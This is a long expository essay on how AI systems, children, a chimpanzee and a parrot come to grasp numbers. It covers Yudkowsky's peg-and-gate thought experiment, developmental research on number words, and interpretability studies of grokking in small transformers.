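The AI could also link the items in two groups that are both in front of it, without recalling any trio. It would then have the concept of "as many as" and, when some items are left over, "fewer than". Yudkowsky noticed that he had arrived at "as many as" by modifying "five", although "as many as" is simpler. He concluded that a learner would probably acquire the simpler concept first.

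### Pegs, holes and gates

Yudkowsky argues that the AI would come to link things one to one because doing so is useful in the physical world. Anyone who puts pegs into holes finds that a peg can't fill two holes and that two pegs won't fit into one hole.

The AI would first learn that objects persist and don't turn up in two places at once. From this it could learn to pair things uniquely, so that each peg goes with one hole. It would also learn to look for complete pairings, with no peg or hole left over. Together, these make one-to-one correspondence. Later, on another task, the AI might notice that all the right answers pair off with one particular group. It could then keep that group as its exemplar and test other groups by pairing them with it, which would give it the concept of three.

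Yudkowsky wanted the steps to be small so that the AI could locate its mistakes. Suppose it tried to learn three all at once, with a faulty procedure that sometimes linked the same spoon twice. Two spoons would then pass as three. The AI might discover that its answer was wrong, but it couldn't tell whether the fault was in the remembered trio, the linking or the check for leftovers. An AI working with pegs would find the mistake much sooner, because a peg it tried to use twice would already be in another hole.

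Programmers would set the AI a series of small puzzles in a simple simulated world, for instance one made of billiard balls. To teach one-to-one correspondence, they might give it nine pegs and three sets of holes: one of four, one of three and one of two. The AI would have to divide the pegs among three rooms, one for each set, before putting any in the holes, and it would fail if a room had too few pegs.

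To teach a number, they would use a row of gates. At each gate the AI chooses one of four groups of balls, and the gate opens if the group has three balls, whatever their size, position or movement. The AI succeeds when it passes ten gates in a row on the first try. Yudkowsky calculates that with two options at each gate, a guesser would succeed once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With four options, it would be once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The groups keep changing, so the AI can't succeed by remembering earlier answers. Yudkowsky preferred this to showing the AI a series of trios because the AI would experience needing the concept and using it successfully.

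Even so, the AI might pass every gate without learning the number. Yudkowsky points out that if the AI takes about the same time to process each ball, it could go by the total time, just as it went by colour in the game with the lock. He puts the time for five balls at about 20 milliseconds, so three would take about 12. The AI would then have the concept of things that take about 12 milliseconds to process, which happens to fit all the right answers. Psychologists had similarly mistaken infants' responses to the length of the outlines for responses to number.

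Yudkowsky thought that the programmers might need a fairly complicated puzzle to rule this out. They could, for example, include some complicated balls, three of which take as long to process as five plain ones. An AI that went by time would then choose the wrong group. The two concepts are easy to confuse on a limited set of examples, but they lead to different behaviour.

### A counter that somebody else supplies

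This is a laborious way to get something a programmer could supply in a few minutes. Yudkowsky admits that five is a bad example in this respect, since no designer would forget about numbers. His aim was to show how an AI could form a concept its designers hadn't thought of. But he also argues that pairing is better than a built-in counter even for numbers.

He compares it with a detector that instantly registers how many billiard balls there are, up to 2³² − 1 (about 4.3 billion), and reports each quantity with its own label. This is far more efficient than linking balls to remembered cups and would solve many problems immediately. But if the balls lay in three clusters, the detector couldn't count the clusters unless the programmer had provided for that. It also couldn't count two flashes and a beep as three events.

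Yudkowsky asks at what point such an AI would understand the number: when it could count apples, events in two different senses, or its own thoughts. A programmer can easily add any of these as a special case, but there will always be another case to add. Pairing, by contrast, works for anything the AI can pick out as separate items.

Yudkowsky calls one defect of the built-in concept opacity, meaning that the AI can't take the concept apart. An AI that knows three by pairing can change the rule about leftovers to get "at least three", but the detector's label for three has no parts to change. Yudkowsky compares this with EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat reported that the hardest part of building it was finding a way to write the rules in pieces, so that changes would sometimes improve them instead of just breaking the program.

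The other defect of a detector is that it may come without related concepts. An AI that learned three from pegs and holes also has the concepts of a leftover, a complete pairing and "as many as". An AI with a detector may have none of these to use when it meets a problem that three doesn't quite fit.

This underrates built-in counters. Programming languages have a single routine that counts the items in a list, whether they are apples, clusters or other lists, so programmers don't need to add a special case for each. If the counter outputs binary numerals instead of unrelated labels, one comparison shows whether there are at least three items, and adding 1 gives the next number. Yudkowsky himself made a similar point about processors in *Artificial Addition*. His complaint about opacity applies to a counter whose labels have no structure, which a sensible engineer wouldn't build.

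A general counter does need something to decide what counts as one item and supply the list, but pairing needs this too. Yudkowsky leaves it to the AI's senses to divide a scene into objects. If the senses merged the two friends at the turnstile into one shape, the AI would link both friends to a single cup and make the same mistake as the counter. The only advantage of the AI that practised with pegs is that it could have learned what such mistakes lead to. If it mistakes two pegs for one, they won't fit into one hole, which gives it a reason to look again.

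### Three without two or four

Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would have the category "five", not that it would understand arithmetic. He says that having "five" doesn't even imply having "four" or "six". He doesn't explain how the AI would form the general concept of number.

An AI that had got through the gates for three would therefore be nearly the opposite of a calculator. It could reliably recognize trios, such as three spoons or three knocks, which is a large part of what a calculator lacks. But it couldn't add 3 and 4, and it might not know that three comes after two. Without a sequence, it wouldn't yet have the number three on Benacerraf's view.

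The AI might be close to having a number sequence, though. Suppose it applied "more than three" to some spoons and found just one left over. It could keep that group as the exemplar of a new concept, four, and get five from four in the same way. To add 3 and 4, it could picture a remembered trio next to a remembered group of four and look for the exemplar that pairs off with all of them. But each number would need its own exemplar, and for 5,729 the AI would have to remember 5,729 things. People use numerals instead. The AI would also have to realize that it could always take another step, because any collection of exemplars is finite, just as a table of sums is.

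The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a different reason to doubt that pairing alone is enough. In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he treated meaning as having many linked ways of knowing a thing. On this account, no single procedure is required for an AI to mean three. Someone might know three by pairing, by counting, as the number of corners of a triangle, and as one more than two. A triangle is quick to recognize, but it doesn't help with three knocks or three coins in a row. The other ways can be used in those cases, or to check the answer.

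Yudkowsky's design allows more than one way of recognizing three. Each group that the AI labels by pairing becomes another example of the concept, and the AI may find features that the examples often share. After seeing many trios of billiard balls, it might come to expect a triangle and use that as a hint but not a requirement.

On Minsky's account, understanding also comes in degrees. A calculator that links "3" only to other numerals would understand "three" a little. An AI that knows only pairing would also understand it a little, but in a different way, and a machine that connected numerals with pairing would understand it better than either. This resembles Hauser's comparison with the glass and the lake, but Minsky's account adds that more understanding consists of more connections that the system can use. Searle would still object that connections between meaningless symbols are meaningless,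 however many there are.

### Does it matter how the concept got there?

Suppose that engineers copy the trained AI to a second computer. The copy has never handled a peg, but it can do everything the original can, so it would be odd to say that only the original understands three. Someone who thinks that history matters could reply that the copy inherits the original's history, since its memories come from the original's experiences. But engineers might also have written the same program by hand, false memories included. That AI could take its concept of three apart and make "at least three" from it just as well.

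So if the resulting abilities really are equal, Yudkowsky's reasons for preferring a self-built concept don't favor the AI that built it, because they all concern what an AI can do with the concept and its parts. In his argument, how the AI got the concept matters because a concept with all its connections is hard to write by hand, so having the AI build it is the practical way to get one. It also matters as evidence, since knowing that an AI learned pairing from pegs before it learned three gives us some reason to expect, even without testing it, that it will cope with a new kind of collection.

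Someone who thinks a concept is about trios only because trios helped produce it won't accept this. They can say that the AI written by hand merely behaves as if it had the concept. They take a concept's history to be part of what understanding is, while Yudkowsky's argument requires that history only as a means of producing understanding.

If history is only a means, other means might work too. Yudkowsky expected that programmers would have to plan the whole series of puzzles, which he considered a major effort. *Artificial Addition* likewise makes fun of researchers who hope to get machine arithmetic from the web without first understanding arithmetic. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) replies that the story has not aged well, now that language models exist. A commenter there defends the story by saying it was about the builders, who haven't found a way to understand arithmetic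 if they produce a language model that can do it but are as confused about it as before. Both points can be right, because engineers may train a machine that has a well-connected concept of three without having planned the concept or knowing that it is there.

### Deleting "three"

Yudkowsky's *Truly Part Of You* (2007), the sequel to *Artificial Addition*, proposes that people test their knowledge by asking whether they could regenerate it if it were deleted from their minds. A machine that has only stored the fact that seven plus six is thirteen can't regenerate it, so a person would have to type it in again. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who has only heard from a physicist that light is waves is in the same position and would have to ask again.

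If we delete the remembered trio and the label "three" from the pairing AI, it can relearn the concept the next time it comes to a row of gates, because it still knows how to pair things. If we delete pairing as well, it can go back to pegs and holes. Yudkowsky says that deeper deletions make the test stricter. An AI that relies on a built-in detector, and has no other way to compare groups, can't recover from losing it. The copied AI and the one written by hand would do as well as the original, so the test doesn't depend on an AI's history. The test also gives us a reason to care about the AI's other concepts, which we would overlook if we only asked it for three spoons.

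The same post describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns, so the bucket holds one pebble for each absent sheep. An apprentice who has learned this as a ritual can carry it out perfectly on an ordinary day. But if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble, he won't know what to do, while the shepherd knows that one pebble now has no matching sheep and takes it out. The shepherd might also automate part of the work using a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, which wouldn't occur to the apprentice.

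One reader commented under the post that he learns as little as possible by rote and derives the rest when he needs it, so his knowledge is so compressed that he couldn't keep recovering it for long if someone removed pieces at random. This is a good objection, because a mathematician who derives everything from a few principles may understand them very well and still be unable to replace one that is lost. The test therefore works better for results than for the principles they are derived from.

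People would also do badly if the deletion removed enough, since hardly anyone could reinvent counting from nothing, and most of us learned the number words from other people. But someone who lost only "three" and kept two, four and the practice of counting would soon notice a gap in the sequence and could fill it without being shown a trio. The pairing AI couldn't do this unless it had gone on to build a sequence.

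Another way to find out whether an AI has the parts of a concept is to ask it to explain an answer. William Rapaport, who replied to Hauser in the calculator debate, worked with Albert Goldfain on a counting agent called Cassie, which was meant to justify its answers. If the pairing AI could report its steps, it could explain that each cup went with a different spoon and that nothing was left over. The AI with a detector could only repeat its label. A justification alone proves little, because a programmer could store it along with the answer. It would be better evidence if it changed with the case. For example, if the agent learned that it had linked one spoon twice, it should withdraw its answer and explain why.

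### The clerk again

Searle's argument could be applied to such an AI unchanged, because the AI would still run a program that the clerk could run by hand. She would receive slips of paper from the simulated world and follow rules for storing marks, comparing them and revising the rules themselves. After years of this, the AI would have its concept of three, but she might not know that any of the slips had been about pegs. Searle could say that a history of handling symbols is only more symbol handling. Anyone who found his argument convincing for addition should find it convincing here too. The reply that the whole room understands is also still available, and its defenders would have more in the room to cite as evidence.

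But pairing avoids one difficulty with the adder, where exchanging the labels 0 and 1 turned three into twelve. If the clerk is given two slips, marked ▲●▲ and ●●▲, and told to join each mark on one to a different mark on the other, she will have none left over. If ▲ and ● are then exchanged on both slips, each still has three marks, and the marks still pair off. She doesn't have to interpret the marks as numerals, because the number she is testing for is how many marks there are.

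Searle could answer that an observer must also decide what counts as one mark. In a computer, a pictured spoon may be a pattern of voltages spread over many circuits, with no visible edge around it. But the observer can't divide the patterns however she likes. If she counted two pictured spoons as one, she would find the AI linking that one spoon to two cups, against its own rule. Her division has to fit the rule for every group the AI handles, so she has much less choice than she had with the turnstile counter. She could accept that the AI sorts groups by whether they have three members and still ask, with Searle, whether the AI itself understands anything in doing so.

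## Children, a chimpanzee and a parrot learning number words

Yudkowsky's AI would learn to recognize trios before it had a word for them, whereas children usually start with the words. A two- or three-year-old may recite "one" to "ten" without a mistake while touching each toy in a row once, but hand over a fistful when asked for three. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) describe children who grab a handful in this way. Even when an experimenter reminds them how many apples a puppet wanted and asks them to fix the number, they don't count.

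Unlike Benacerraf's patient under the ether mask, these children do more than recite, since they give each toy exactly one word. But they lack the cardinality principle, the rule that the last word in a correct count is the number of items. Until they learn it, counting is a game with words and toys, rather like pointing at people while saying "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".

### Asking for three

Asking the child "how many?" after she has counted may not reveal the gap, because she can repeat the last word she said. Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, note that children sometimes do this even after saying the number words badly out of order or failing to give each item one word. Some children also think the last word refers to the last toy they touched rather than to all the toys.

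In experiments reported in 1990 and 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn asked children to produce a collection of a given size, which psychologists now call the give-a-number task. In the version used in *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities*, the child has ten rubber ducks and a blue plate that serves as a pond. The experimenter first asks her to put one duck in the pond. After each attempt at two or more, the experimenter asks her to count the ducks to make sure, whether or not the number was right, so that the request doesn't reveal whether she made a mistake. If she succeeds, the experimenter next asks for a number one higher, up to six, and if she fails, for a number one lower.

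*Early number word learning* classed a child as a three-knower if she gave the right number of toy cars at least two times out of three when asked for three, but not when asked for four. A child who always gave three cars, whatever the request, wouldn't qualify because she would already have failed when asked for one.

According to Condry and Spelke (2008), most of Wynn's two-and-a-half-year-olds gave a single object when she asked for one, and more than one when she asked for any other number. Children then learn the exact meanings of the next words in order. "Two" comes some six to nine months after "one", "three" a few months after that, and then "four". Pepperberg and Carey (2012), in *Grey Parrot Number Acquisition*, summarize what the remaining words mean to a child at each stage. In simplified form, this is what she would hand over:

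| Child | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-knower | 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| Two-knower | 1 | 2 | more than 2 | more than 2 |
| Three-knower | 1 | 2 | 3 | more than 3 |
| Knows the cardinality principle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The step to the last row is different from the others. Once the child has learned the first three or four number words, she discovers how to use counting and can then hand over any number of objects she can count to, without spending months on "five" and more months on "six". This usually happens one to two years after she first learned to recite the list. Sarnecka and colleagues report that researchers have found the same stages in children who speak Japanese and Mandarin Chinese.

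The table may understate what younger children know. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) discuss experiments on whether children know that each number word means one specific quantity. Children passed two of the three tests before they understood the cardinality principle. So a three-knower may know that "five" means a specific number without knowing which one.

A three-knower can reliably hand over three spoons, so a test that asked only for three couldn't distinguish her from an adult. But she can't hand over five, although she can say "five" and count to it. She can seem to understand "three" without having any general idea of number, much as the pairing AI could have "three" without "two" or "four".

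The one-knower has the kind of mind that Searle says an adding machine lacks. She has beliefs and experiences, and her thoughts are about things. She can also say "three" at the right point in a count, but she doesn't know what it means. So even if Searle is right that understanding requires intentionality, a system can have intentionality in general and still not understand the word "three".

### Do children start out knowing how to count?

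Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued in 1978 that children don't have to discover the principles of counting, because they are born with them. There are five:

- Each item gets exactly one label.
- The labels always come in the same order.
- The last label gives the number of items.
- One can count anything.
- It doesn't matter which item one starts with.

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list to analyse how AI models count objects in pictures.

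On this view, a child who learns "one, two, three" only has to recognize that the words can serve as labels. Her mistakes come from poor memory or wandering attention, not from ignorance of what counting is for. This would explain why two-year-olds keep the words in order and give each toy one word even though they apparently gain nothing by it. Defenders also point out that preschoolers readily predict the result of adding or removing a few objects and then check their prediction by counting.

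Wynn's results are hard to reconcile with it. Le Corre and colleagues report that for about a year after memorizing a short list of number words, the children she studied rarely used counting to find out or produce a number, and often blatantly broke the counting principles when they did count. Forgetfulness doesn't explain why a child should be reliable with two but not with three, when counting to three takes only one more word. Some psychologists answer that the give-a-number task is too demanding, because the child has to remember the number and stop when she reaches it, which is harder than saying how many toys are already there. This is a fair criticism of the task as a measure of the cardinality principle. It would explain why a child succeeds later on this task than on others, but it doesn't obviously explain why she learns the words one at a time.

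Research on babies also supported the idea of inborn principles. In a typical experiment, researchers showed a baby pictures of two objects, one after another, until she lost interest, and then showed her a picture of three. She looked for longer, so she had noticed a difference. Some psychologists concluded that babies have a kind of counting without words.

But three squares also have a longer total outline than two squares of the same size. Clearfield and Mix (1999), in *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants' Discrimination of Small Visual Sets*, separated number from outline length by changing the size of the squares. They tested 16 infants between six and eight months old, half with two squares and half with three. The following example is one of theirs, except for the areas, which are calculated from the lengths.

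| Picture | Squares | Total outline | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the infant is used to | 2 | 16 cm | 8 cm² |
| New number, same outline | 3 | 16 cm | 5.3 cm² |
| Same number, new outline | 2 | 24 cm | 18 cm² |

The infants looked significantly longer when the outline changed, but not when the number did. Thirteen of the 16 looked longer at the new outline than at the new number. Clearfield and Mix suggested that infants might be unable to represent number, or might be able to but prefer to use outline when they can.

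Their experiment doesn't show that the infants were responding to outline, and they didn't claim that it did. They noted that area and brightness could have played a part. Judging by the table, area is a serious candidate, because making two squares' outlines one and a half times as long makes their area 2.25 times as large. In *Evidence against continuous variables driving numerical discrimination in infancy*, Starr and Brannon (2015) kept number and area constant and changed only the outline. Seven-month-olds noticed when its length tripled, but not when it doubled. It would be surprising if Clearfield and Mix's infants had reacted to a smaller change in outline alone, though the two studies used different methods.

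Starr and Brannon concluded that infants are no more sensitive to outline than to number. When other researchers repeated Clearfield and Mix's experiment with more infants, the infants noticed changes in both outline and number, so babies don't see only outlines. But the early experiments couldn't show that babies were tracking number, for the same reason that opening ten gates in a row couldn't show that Yudkowsky's AI was tracking number. And a baby who notices the difference between two things and three hasn't necessarily learned a fixed order of labels, or that the last label gives the number.

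### Carey's account

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children construct the cardinality principle out of simpler things, with the memorized list as scaffolding. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* gives an outline of the proposal, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The child memorizes the number words as a meaningless list.
2. She connects "one" with single things and the other words with more than one thing.
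3. She learns which small collections "two", "three" and "four" go with.
4. She notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with having one more thing.
5. She infers that this holds for the rest of the list, so "five" must mean one more than four.

The third step doesn't require her to already have a concept of number. People can keep track of up to about four things by holding a mental symbol for each, and can compare two small collections by pairing off their symbols. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed, with a child's memory of three things in place of the AI's three cups. This account also explains why children learn the first few number words slowly and then stop learning them one at a time, since they would run out of symbols for larger numbers.

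Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations*, give two reasons to doubt that children get the meanings of number words from the approximate number sense. It might seem a simpler source because it covers larger quantities too. But if children learned the words by connecting them to rough quantities, they should be able to look at a large collection and estimate its number in words, and they can't do this for more than four things until six months after they have mastered counting. Their errors with "one" to "four" also lack the pattern that the approximate number sense would produce.

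If Carey is right, people without a list of number words should have trouble with exact numbers above four. Pepperberg and Carey report that there is no evidence of exact mental representations of larger numbers in adults whose cultures have neither number words nor tallies, or in deaf adults who never had access to a language. This fits her account well, but it would also fit the weaker claim that people without a list have less practice with exact numbers, or less use for them.

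The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of learning is impossible. To learn a concept, he thought, one has to form a hypothesis that uses it, which one can't do if one's existing concepts can't express it. Carey's answer is that a child can use a word before she knows what it means. She learns where "five" comes in her counting list long before she learns its meaning, and eventually works out the meaning from its place. This is a good answer for "five", since a child who already has "four" and "one more" can express it. It is less clear that it works for the idea that the numbers never end, because a list that a child has memorized does end.

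The fifth step doesn't follow logically either. Everything she knows about "one" to "four" is consistent with "five" meaning any larger amount, which is roughly what she believed "four" meant when she was a three-knower.

Researchers in the last two years have treated the stages as settled, and the harder question now is what children know after the jump that follows "four". Le (2025), who studied how children extend a number word from one collection to another that matches it, treats the slow, word-by-word learning of "one", "two" and "three" as established. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, use Carey's account as a main motivation for testing whether language models can discover zero. They infer from the jump that children have replaced a separate representation for each number with a representation of the natural numbers.

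Children seem to learn particular numbers before they learn "as many as", the reverse of the order Yudkowsky expected. In five studies, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked three- to five-year-olds to make a collection that matched another exactly. Knowing a few number words wasn't enough to explain who did well. Children who understood how to use counting were more likely to succeed, but even they sometimes failed. So a child can learn to hand over three spoons before she can reliably put out as many spoons as there are cups.

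### Does every number have a next one?

In *How counting represents number*, Sarnecka and Carey (2008) tested whether the jump brings an understanding of successors. They gave 73 children between two and four the give-a-number task and asked them how the number word changes when the number of items changes. Only those who had mastered the give-a-number task seemed to understand that going one word further in the list means adding one item. Many of the others could recite the list and count well, and knew that adults want to hear the last word of a count in answer to "how many?"

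This is what Carey's account predicts. But *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) found that many children who pass the give-a-number task don't have a general rule. They often didn't know which of two number words means more, or that adding one item to a collection means using the next number word. They did better with small numbers than with larger ones they could easily count to. They seemed to learn these facts for particular numbers before learning a general rule.

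A child can therefore count out five toys, or 20, by following a procedure, without knowing that it works because each word stands for one more than the last. Knowing that every number has a next one, including numbers she can't name, requires still more. This makes the conclusion that Zeng and colleagues draw from the jump look premature. Passing with every number on the list is much better evidence of a general idea of number than passing with three, but the child may have gained only a reliable way of counting out objects.

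This also makes it harder to hold machines to the standard of "what children know". A four-year-old who can fetch the right number of plates for dinner may not be able to say how many plates there would be with one more. The clerk's card or a calculator adds one to any number, but can't fetch the right number of plates.

### Ai

Ai, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University, learned numerals without the jump. *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* (Matsuzawa, 1985) reported that at age five she could name the number of items in a display, from one to six, by pressing keys with Arabic numerals. She could also name their colour and kind. Shown five red pencils, she pressed the keys for "red", "pencil" and "5". She did this for 300 types of display, and she preferred to name the number last, although nobody required a particular order.

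Ai's trainers taught her the numerals one at a time. She first learned to touch "1" for one item rather than two, then they added "2", and so on up to "9". After the first four, a child would have begun to infer the rest. But according to Pepperberg and Carey, the later numerals didn't become easier for Ai to learn. The same was true of Sheba, a chimpanzee who learned numerals up to eight with a different research group.

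Ai didn't work out the order of the numerals either. Tomonaga, Matsuzawa and Itakura (1993), in *Teaching Ordinals to a Cardinal-Trained Chimpanzee*, asked her to touch numerals in ascending order, and at first she responded almost at random. They then trained her on all 36 pairs of the nine numerals. A child who knows only "one", "two" and "three" can put those three in order without separate training.

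Other chimpanzees at Kyoto had the reverse of her abilities. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) trained Ai and five others to touch numerals scattered randomly on a screen in ascending order. One chimpanzee, Pal, learned to order the two-digit numerals with 100% accuracy. Unlike Ai, Pal and the other four had no experience of using numerals for quantities. They had been taught only that "3" comes after "2" and before "4", as C comes after B and before D.

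On Benacerraf's view, neither ability would amount to having the number three. When Ai first took the ordering test, she could connect "3" with collections of three but couldn't place it in a sequence. The other five had learned a sequence but hadn't connected it to collections. Ai eventually learned both skills through separate training, and it's hard to tell how much one helped her learn the other.

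Children know the list of number words before they learn what most of the words mean, and Carey's account depends on this. Pepperberg and Carey point out that nobody taught the chimpanzees Ai and Sheba an ordered list first, so neither had the chance to infer quantities from it. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that chimpanzees can't make this inference.

### Alex

Pepperberg and Carey gave that chance to Alex, a Grey parrot whom Pepperberg had been studying for 27 years. He could already say how many items were in a collection of up to six. He had learned "three" and "four" first, then "five" and "two", and finally "six" and "one", and nobody had taught him to recite them. He had also learned to apply the words to the digits 1 to 6, and could then say which of two digits was bigger without any training on their order. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* reports that he could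 also say the sum of two small numbers when he saw only the digits.

Alex had taken years to learn his first six number words, possibly because English is hard for a parrot to pronounce. Pepperberg and Carey therefore separated learning to say a word from learning what it means. Over 13 months, trainers taught him to name the digits 7 and 8, without showing him collections of seven or eight things. His "seven" came out as "sih-none". The trainers then taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Because he was learning two new words, he couldn't succeed by using one new word for every unfamiliar amount.

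The question was whether he would work out how many things the words stood for. His scores were:

| Test | Trained on it? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the digits 6, 7 and 8 | yes | 28 of 30 |
| Saying which of 6, 7 and 8 is bigger or smaller | yes | 13 of 15 |
| Comparing 7 and 8 with all the digits from 1 up | only for 6, 7 and 8 | 21 of 26 |
| Saying how many things are in a collection of seven or eight | no | 22 of 30 |
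| Finding the collection of seven or eight among three collections | no | 12 of 12 |

For the fourth test, Pepperberg and Carey assumed that if the parrot were guessing, he would choose among "six", "seven" and "eight", and so be right about ten times in 30. The items varied in size and arrangement, so he couldn't go by total area or outline. Someone who didn't know what was on the tray confirmed what he had said.

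Alex's perfect score in the last test is weaker evidence than his earliest answers. During the fourth test, which came before it, he got a reward for a right answer and an emphatic "No!" for a wrong one, so he could have learned what the words meant from the feedback. When he gave his earliest answers, he had little or no feedback to learn from. He was right about the first three collections of seven. At the first collection of eight he started to say "seven", corrected himself without help, and then got the next five right.

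On 13 trials the experimenters added or removed one or two things while he watched, and he was right on 11. Once, after he correctly said "eight" and they took two away, he said "six" without hesitating.

The parrot's training, like children's, didn't rule out wrong meanings for the number words. 7 would still be more than 6 and less than 8 if "seven" meant ten things and "eight" meant 20. Pepperberg and Carey suggest that his history helped, because trainers had always taught him numbers that differed by one from each other or from numbers he knew. They also consider whether he used a very sharp approximate number sense, since some human adults can distinguish eight dots from nine without counting. They think this is less likely because that sense compares quantities by ratio. It treats the step from 2 to 3 like the step from 6 to 9, so it wouldn't naturally suggest that the next number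 word means one more.

They conclude that Alex implicitly represented the rule that leads from each number to its successor, but this goes further than the evidence. He applied the right pattern to two new numerals, which no other animal is known to have done. But the children in Davidson, Eng and Barner's study could use many more numerals correctly and still lack the general rule. Showing that Alex had more than they did would require a test with further numerals.

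Pepperberg and Carey suggest trying the same experiment with chimpanzees like Pal, who know the order of the numerals but not the quantities. If knowing the list makes the jump possible, the chimpanzee should learn what "5" and "6" stand for in far fewer trials than she needed for "1" and "2". If she doesn't, it might be because, unlike Alex, she hasn't first practised both naming small collections and picking them out by name.

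## Small networks that learn arithmetic from examples

Ai and Alex learned numerals from trainers who showed them things to count, but the neural networks whose arithmetic researchers understand best learned only from sums and their answers. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's answers get closer to the right ones, without anyone giving the network a rule for adding like the one on the clerk's card.

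Most of these experiments use clock arithmetic, which mathematicians call modular arithmetic. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Arithmetic modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6. One adds as usual and subtracts 7 if the result is 7 or more, so 5 + 4 = 9 − 7 = 2. There are only 49 pairs to add, so a researcher can check every one.

### From memorizing to adding

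Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer is the kind of network used for language models, and this one was very small. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3 or that 12 contains a 1 and a 2. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

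The network soon got all the practice sums right but did badly on sums it had never seen, as a table of stored answers would. Only after about 10,000 passes through the practice sums did its accuracy on the unseen ones rise to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered grokking by forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

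The jump depends on weight decay, a part of the training that keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Without this or some similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues' networks only memorized. Storing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than a general method does, so weight decay favours the method once the network has one. The network began by looking up stored sums, like the calculators in Yudkowsky's story, and ended up with something more like the clerk's card.

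### Adding angles

The method Nanda and colleagues found is easier to follow with a small modulus such as 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally around a circle, so each step is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Adding 5 and 4 means turning five steps from 0 and then four more. Those nine steps make one full turn plus two steps, ending at 2.

The network stores the position of each number as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. It can then add the angles A and B using two identities from school trigonometry:

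cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The number 5 has an angle of 257.1° and coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The number 4 has an angle of 205.7° and coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Putting these into the identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position it has computed. The highest score wins:

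| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps away from 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five. Moving from one number to the next means turning 14/113 of the way around one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way around the others. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer may score well on some but not all. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the number next to it about −2.

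### Testing the explanation

It is easy to see patterns in thousands of weights, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation. They first split the network's activity into regular waves and found that 433 of its 512 neurons each mostly followed a single wave that matched one of the five circles. They then removed parts of the network's output. Its error rose a lot when they removed any one of the five circles. When they removed everything except the circles, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding to the error.

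They could also measure how well the circles worked at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circles gradually formed, although the test results hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorized sums, and the test score finally jumped. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the network began learning the circles thousands of passes later than it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking what a network learns.

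### The pizza

Other networks seem to get the same answers by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, which also starts with numbers on a circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Modulo 7, the pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1. The network only has to find which line a midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using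 several circles helps here too. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two different circuits. They compared hundreds of networks and found midpoints even in the type that was supposed to use the Clock, which they say "does not occur naturally in practice". But the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) look like clocks. They all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. The dispute isn't settled, but the network's design may matter, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks which keep the two inputs separate at first don't produce the pizza pattern.

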